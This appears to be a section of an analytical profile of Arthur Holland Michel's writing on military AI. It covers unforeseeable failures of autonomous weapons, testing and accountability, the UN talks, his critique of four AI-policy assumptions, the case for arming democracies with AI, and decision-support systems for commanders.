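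Testing helps if it reveals the fault. If a camera mistook trees for civilians in tests, soldiers know to watch for that error, but they have no reason to suspect that it will mistake a cluster of hot radiators for people if it was never tested on one.

### Remedies and responsibility

Countries are supposed to review new weapons to make sure they can use them lawfully. Spazian and colleagues draw on both of Holland Michel's reports to set out what such a review would have to do for an autonomous weapon. Reviewers would measure its reliability in the places where the military intends to use it, and model how it could fail and with what effects. They would check that the training and testing conditions closely matched the real ones. They would also have to judge whether operators could notice a problem and respond to it.

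The paper conceded that this is not yet possible, because existing testing methods need a major overhaul. If a system keeps learning, reviewers may also have to repeat their work whenever it changes. Technical fixes can create new problems. A backup system, for example, adds complexity and may make operators less watchful. Artificial data can fill some gaps in training, but UNIDIR (2023) warned that they also carry significant risks. Developers can only simulate conditions that someone has thought of, so artificial data are least useful against the failures that worried Holland Michel most.

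Spazian and colleagues described a paradox in assigning responsibility for such failures. If testing has given an army no specific reason to expect a certain data problem, the army has no duty to prepare for it, and it seems unfair to blame anyone if the problem leads to civilian deaths. But everyone involved knew that autonomous systems fail, which is itself a reason to expect harm.

A driver who speeds through fog is responsible for a crash even if he didn't know which car he would hit. Similarly, a commander could be responsible for using an autonomous weapon in a place where any serious error was likely to kill civilians. But the commander would need some idea of how likely a serious error was.

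Investigators can also have trouble finding out what happened. In March 2021, a UN panel of experts reported that drones had "hunted down and remotely engaged" retreating fighters in Libya the year before. The weapons it named included the Kargu-2, a small Turkish attack drone that it described as able to attack without a data link to its operator. The panel did not establish that a drone had chosen its own target or killed anyone, though many news outlets took this to be the first attack by an autonomous weapon. Holland Michel wrote about the strike for Defense One in 2021. A drone under remote control and one that picks its own target can leave the same wreckage, so an investigator may be unable to tell them apart without the system's internal records.

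### Can testers estimate the unknown?

In *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems*, Li, Hays and colleagues (2026) adapted a statistical method to estimate the probability of failures that nobody has seen yet. Statisticians use the method to estimate how likely the next animal they see is to belong to a species they have not yet recorded. If new species keep turning up, many more are probably still missing from the list. Li and colleagues treated each kind of failure as a species.

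A tester picks tasks at random from the conditions in which people will use the system and records each new kind of failure. *R* is the probability that the next run will produce a kind of failure not seen before. The tester chooses a tolerance *ε* and an error rate *α*, and the method gives a stopping point at which *R* is below *ε* with a probability of at least 1 − *α*. With *ε* at 1 percent and *α* at 5 percent, the tester will stop too early at most one time in twenty. This holds even if the tester checks the result after every run.

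Showing that a system has a lower failure rate takes many more test runs. In the simplest case, a system that fails in 1 percent of runs has about a 5 percent chance of completing 300 runs without a failure (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so 300 clean runs are good evidence of a failure rate below 1 percent. A tester would need about 30,000 clean runs to show in the same way that the rate is below 1 in 10,000.

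Li and colleagues tested their method on artificial data and on records of AI agents that write software. For such agents, the method greatly weakens Holland Michel's claim that the failures are impossible to anticipate. A developer still cannot know what form the failures will take, but can calculate an upper limit on how often they will occur. That limit is valid only if the test tasks resemble real use or the tester knows how they differ. An army cannot know how its tests will differ from a war that has not started, and its enemy will look for whatever the testers left out. Holland Michel's pessimism therefore still seems justified for weapons.

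### Are machines worse than people?

When *Known Unknowns* came out, Holland Michel said that autonomous systems were unique because their failures were "wide, inevitable and unforeseeable" (UNIDIR, 2021). "Unique" is too strong, because airliners and nuclear plants have also failed in ways their engineers had not imagined. UNIDIR's own 2016 study of accidents had pointed out that any complex, hazardous technology can do harm its designers did not intend, according to a summary in the institute's list of publications (UNIDIR, 2021).

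Autonomous systems have an additional way to fail because they have to interpret their surroundings. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) notes that a small change in the input can produce a chaotic change in the output. That makes it hard to infer from one successful test how the system would behave in a slightly different situation.

Human soldiers also make terrible mistakes, and they can be tired, frightened or prejudiced. Defenders of autonomous weapons argue that machines without these weaknesses could kill fewer civilians. Spazian and colleagues acknowledged that there might be a moral obligation to use a weapon that reduced overall harm. Neither of Holland Michel's reports can settle whether machines would kill fewer civilians, because he did not compare their error rates with those of soldiers.

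Whatever the error rates turn out to be, one reason for caution is that a faulty software update could make every drone that installs it mistake a shovel for a rifle. A soldier who does so makes a single mistake, which the soldier next to him may notice.

Research from 2025 and 2026 largely supports Holland Michel's account of the problem, but much of it restates his argument without testing it. *Technical Risks of (Lethal) Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) gives a good example of how data go out of date: an army may change its uniforms during a war. UNIDIR's *AI in the Military Domain* (2025) still names poor and biased data as a cause of unpredictable harm.

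Self-driving cars offer better evidence, because companies have operated them in real traffic. In *What Self-Driving Car Operations Can Teach Us About Incorporating AI into Weapons*, Cummings (2026) expected weapons to have similar reliability problems, including poor handling of uncertainty and faults that stay hidden until some situation triggers them. Weapons may be harder to make reliable than cars, because an enemy will try to make them fail.

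With language models, the problem now affects military advice as well as weapons. *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025) says the models' answers are hard to predict even when the models work as designed, and that they can find patterns in noisy data where none exist. It also argues that thorough evaluation can make the models more predictable, a more hopeful view than the one in *Known Unknowns*.

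### The UN talks

In 2021, Spazian and colleagues told the expert group that a system carrying out every step of a mission by itself was probably not feasible, militarily desirable or lawful. They said limited autonomy, for specific tasks under specific conditions, could be lawful. Their judgment concerned the technology of the time and was based on exercises UNIDIR had held with 198 experts from 75 countries.

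The group took a similar direction in its 2023 report, agreeing that countries should, where necessary, limit the types of target that such weapons can attack, as well as how long, how widely and on what scale they operate. These limits make sense as a response to known unknowns because they reduce the damage from a failure without requiring anyone to predict it. But they are not a treaty, and *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) criticized existing treaties for not even distinguishing modern AI weapons from older autonomous ones.

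The group's current mandate is to agree on the elements of a possible instrument, without deciding in advance whether it will be legally binding. It met in March and September 2025, according to Privacy International (2026), and ended the year with a draft that not all its members had accepted. The 2026 sessions were its last opportunity to finish the work before the convention's review conference that year. Because the group decides by consensus, a single government can block an agreement.

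## The Carnegie Council fellowship, policy arguments and current work

While he was working for UNIDIR, Holland Michel was also a senior fellow at Carnegie Council in New York. His connection to the Council went back to at least August 2013, the date of an article on ethical standards for civilian drones that it lists among his work. The Council was calling him a senior fellow by April 20, 2020, and still did on May 17, 2024, in a website notice titled *A new Red Cross report says AI introduces risk of "unaccountable errors"*. His profile on the Council's website now lists him as a former senior fellow and a former member of the advisory board of its Artificial Intelligence and Equality Initiative, but does not give the date he left. An older author page at Just Security still lists him as a current fellow.

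In April 2020 he recorded a podcast about surveillance and the coronavirus for the Council, as American states and European countries were considering how to end their quarantines. In 2023 he wrote that several governments had used the pandemic to call for faster adoption of AI, although studies had found that AI projects related to COVID-19 mostly fell short of expectations.

He published his main policy arguments of these years with other organizations. These arguments rely more on other people's evidence than his counts and reporting did, so their strength depends heavily on whether his conclusions follow from that evidence.

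### Four assumptions in AI policy

Chatham House, a policy institute in London, published Holland Michel's *Recalibrating assumptions on AI* in April 2023. For the paper, he reviewed national AI strategies, draft laws and technical research, and gathered comments at an expert roundtable in March 2022. He concluded that governments were basing policy on four assumptions that they rarely questioned.

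| Assumption | Holland Michel's counterpoint |
|---|---|
| AI has unlimited potential to do tasks that normally require human intelligence | It has imitated only narrow parts of human intelligence, and may remain ineffective for some uses for many years |
| Countries that want better AI should collect and share as much relevant data as they can | Some uses of AI do not benefit, and the risks of collecting the data may outweigh the gains |
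| Countries must develop and deploy AI faster than their rivals | Racing may prevent a country from adopting AI in ways that serve the public |
| Developers can encode ethical principles in AI | Ethical AI may also require reform of the organizations and societies that use it |

The paper is strongest where he traces a claim to its source. In 2017 the consulting firm PwC forecast that AI could make the world economy up to 14 percent larger in 2030, a gain of $15.7 trillion. The United Arab Emirates combined this forecast with its own statistics, assumed that every industry would automate as much as it could, and estimated a potential gain of about $91 billion. An Australian government paper appears to have relied on the same forecast. Several governments can therefore seem to agree about the value of AI when they are all relying on one forecast.

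He was equally skeptical of the indexes that rank countries by their readiness for AI. Poland had made it a national policy goal to rank in the top ten of one index. But some of the rankings used data from LinkedIn, where people describe their own skills, and some exaggerate. Holland Michel had faced a similar problem in his survey of counter-drone products, which relied on what manufacturers said about themselves.

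He argued that more data is not always better, because a medical system trained on one hospital's patients may do worse at another hospital in the same country. Collecting data also creates risks that are hard to reverse. Microsoft took down a public set of images of more than 100,000 "celebrities", many of them journalists, after it emerged that companies building surveillance technology had used it. The removal did not affect existing copies. Privacy rules offer limited protection, because a later government can repeal them or outlaw something that the data show people doing when it was legal, such as seeking an abortion.

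His account of what AI can do is now out of date. He wrote that companies had yet to deploy self-driving cars at scale, and he raised the possibility that the AI boom was already waning, though he allowed that breakthroughs might be "right around the corner". The boom was not waning, and AI systems now do far more than the ones he described. He also made the useful suggestion that policymakers ask what harm a policy would do if AI stopped improving. In 2023 it would have been at least as useful to ask what would happen if AI improved much faster than expected.

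The argument about ethics depends less on the state of the technology. Buying unbiased software will not make a predatory lender treat its customers fairly, and an organization that hides its own decisions is unlikely to explain its AI's decisions. Still, a less biased system is better than a more biased one, even in an unfair company, and social reform can take decades. Holland Michel accepted some of this. He wanted governments to stop presenting audits and explainable AI as complete solutions, not to give up on them.

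His main practical proposal was to assess an AI system before a government builds or funds it. The assessors would estimate its benefits without counting on future breakthroughs. They would ask whether the organization could monitor the system and answer for its effects, and whether something other than AI could do the job with less risk.

This proposal is hard to reconcile with an earlier passage in the paper, where he called it misleading to weigh AI's risks against its benefits. His example was fraud-detection software, where a gain in efficiency is not comparable to a false accusation. But the assessment he proposed would weigh risks against benefits, and that is the more sensible position. A hospital that rejects a diagnostic tool because it makes mistakes should also consider the patients its doctors misdiagnose without it. Holland Michel also wanted AI's failures to count for more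 than its successes when governments judge whether it is ready. That is reasonable if the existing method works well, but much less so if that method is already doing serious harm.

### The case for arming democracies with AI

Holland Michel extended his criticism of the AI race to military uses in *Is AI the Right Sword for Democracy?*, which the online journal Just Security published in November 2023. Thousands of Silicon Valley employees had refused to work on military AI a few years earlier, but some executives and investors were now presenting that work as a duty. David Ulevitch, a partner at the investment firm a16z, said that "democracy demands a sword". The weapons company Anduril wrote of an "arsenal of democracy". Holland Michel thought these appeals were really aimed at the politicians who control military budgets, for whom a vote against AI could look like a vote for Russia or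 China.

He identified three assumptions behind their case. The first was that AI wins wars. He wrote that militaries had invested in machine learning for more than a decade but had not widely adopted it for fighting. Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had suggested that software was giving Ukraine an advantage, but the company had shared no figures to support this.

Holland Michel also disputed the idea that only AI can defeat AI. He argued that an army could destroy the networks an enemy's AI needs, use tactics missing from its training data, or fool its cameras with unusual camouflage. He pointed out that Russia's most effective defense against Ukrainian drones was to jam their radio signals.

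The jamming example also supports the other side. Holland Michel found in his 2019 survey of counter-drone products that jamming a radio link does not stop a drone that can fly without one. An army that keeps losing drones to jammers therefore has a good reason to put more AI on board.

His claim about adoption is also out of date. In *AI in Military Decision Support Systems*, Nadibaidze, Bode and Zhang reviewed developments up to 2024, with the Pentagon's Project Maven as one of three main cases, and cited reports from war zones that armed forces were increasingly using AI in decisions about force. But widespread use does not show that AI decides wars, and Holland Michel was right to ask companies for evidence.

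The second assumption was that AI would make war more humane, because machines do not get tired, angry or vengeful. Holland Michel replied that the promised human control would reduce the promised advantage. An algorithm that needs human approval before each step cannot act at "machine speed", and a pilot has less control over ten autonomous drones than over one.

This is the best argument in the article, although the conflict is more severe for some weapons than for others. An interceptor that shoots down missiles can be both fast and fairly predictable because its task is so narrow. Holland Michel's prediction that war with swarms of thousands of autonomous weapons would be "cataclysmic in its messiness" is weaker. He offered no evidence about how such swarms would perform, and little existed.

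The third assumption was that democracies could easily control the dangers AI posed to them. Holland Michel compared AI to drones, which the United States was the first country to use extensively in war. Others later used drones to commit atrocities, and more than one democracy used them for surveillance and intimidation. To make military AI safe, he thought, democracies would need new testing methods, independent audits, better training and public agreement about acceptable risks. He conceded that the time this takes probably puts them behind authoritarian rivals.

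After that concession, his case depends heavily on the first assumption. Careful testing weakens a democracy's military position only slightly if AI gives armies a small advantage, but if the advantage is large, he is asking democracies to accept a serious military disadvantage. A country that loses a war may lose its democratic institutions too. He did not estimate how large the disadvantage would be.

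His opponents can also argue that nobody can opt out of a race. Schneier on Security's *Is AI Good for Democracy?*, an essay about civilian uses of AI, calls the arms race dynamic "inevitable" because everyone in a contest has an incentive to use new technology and, without new regulation, is free to do so. Parliaments can regulate companies and lobbyists, but rival armies have no such authority above them, and a single government can block an agreement at the UN talks in Geneva. So the pressure to race is probably stronger between armies than in most civilian contests. But a country under that pressure can still choose which systems to build, and it gains nothing by rushing out systems that don't work.

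### Systems that advise commanders

Holland Michel had been trying since at least January 2020 to draw attention to military AI that does not fire weapons. That month he wrote *The Killer Algorithms Nobody's Talking About* for Foreign Policy. He wrote about decision-support systems again for MIT Technology Review in 2023, and then wrote a full report on them, *Decisions, Decisions, Decisions*, for the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC).

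He drew on interviews and research for the report, according to Geneva Academy's *Artificial Intelligence in Military Decision Making* (2024). The academy and the ICRC launched the report in Geneva on May 14, 2024, along with another on two expert workshops they had held in November 2022.

According to the ICRC, decision-support systems "directly and often significantly influence" the people they advise, and will become much more capable as AI, data collection and communications improve.

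The influence can be strong even when the human is free to refuse. Suppose a system scores 200 buildings and shows a commander the five most likely to be enemy headquarters. She can reject all five, but she will probably never look at the other 195, and her screen won't show whether the real headquarters is among them. If one of the five is a school, she may have only its score to judge it by.

Carnegie Council noted that, in summarizing the report, the magazine Fast Company emphasized the risk of "unaccountable errors". If the commander strikes the school, she can say that she trusted the system, while its developers can say that the decision was hers. To judge either defense, investigators would need to know what the screen showed and how much time she had.

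Commanders have good reasons to want these tools. Probasco, Toner and colleagues (2025), in *AI for Military Decision-Making*, described officers who must quickly combine a great deal of information to make life-and-death decisions. Supporters add that people rely on mental shortcuts and make mistakes, so AI could reduce civilian suffering by targeting more precisely. The ICRC's *Will AI fundamentally alter how wars are initiated, fought and concluded?* (2024) presents this argument and the reply that AI's decisions could be as bad or worse.

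Human advisers also choose what to show a commander, and their omissions can be just as hard to notice, so it is not enough to object that an AI system influences her. But she can ask an adviser how he knows something, and she may have learned over the years when to doubt him. Zhou and Greipl (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in military decision-making*, saw a challenge to human judgment in the way AI systems work. They called the erosion of judgment "potential", and the evidence doesn't support a stronger claim without a study of how commanders decide with and without such systems.

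In a 2025 submission to the UN, the ICRC said that computer tools must "support, rather than hinder or replace, human decision-making". The principle is sensible but hard to enforce, because an army can describe almost any system with an approval button as support. It would help to know how long commanders spend on each recommendation and how often they reject one. A very low rejection rate could mean the system is excellent or that nobody is checking it. To tell which, inspectors would also have to slip in some recommendations they knew to be wrong.

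Wood and colleagues argued in February 2026 that criticisms of one kind of military AI often do not apply to another. Some of Holland Michel's criticisms apply to both autonomous weapons and the decision-support systems that commanders use. Bad data, for example, can mislead either one, possibly without warning. Others apply to only one. An autonomous weapon may strike a target that no person chose, whereas a decision-support system leaves the choice to a person. That person may trust the system's recommendation too much, a problem that does not arise when a weapon is already acting alone.

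These differences support Holland Michel's view that decision-support systems need a debate of their own. A treaty on autonomous weapons could succeed completely without changing the situation of the commander with the five buildings. But the differences also count against treating all decision-support systems alike, since software that plans fuel deliveries raises different problems from software that recommends targets.

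By 2026 researchers were worried about decisions well above the level of a single strike. *Computer says, "war"?* (2026) examines existing AI systems that could influence whether and when a state goes to war, and reports early signs of that influence. A government deciding on war usually has more time and more advisers than an officer choosing a target, so the danger of a hasty approval is smaller. But the problem with data may be worse. Developers can test target recognition on thousands of images, whereas wars are rare and differ greatly, which leaves few cases for checking advice about starting one.

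Outsiders still know too little about how armies use these systems to say how often commanders follow bad advice. Holland Michel's argument is therefore stronger as a reason to investigate the harm than as an estimate of it.

### Current work

Carnegie Council's undated profile of Holland Michel describes him as "currently engaged" in research with the ICRC and Chatham House. It was probably written before his reports for the two organizations came out, since it also describes his UNIDIR job, which ended in 2021, as recent.

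In April 2024, the German broadcaster DW quoted him on Iran's missiles and drones after that month's attack, according to Carnegie Council. In May 2024, Just Security published his article *The Machine Got it Wrong?*, about uncertainty, assumptions and bias in military AI. That article and the Red Cross report are his latest confirmed publications, though he may well have published since. His current employer, if he has one, is not confirmed.
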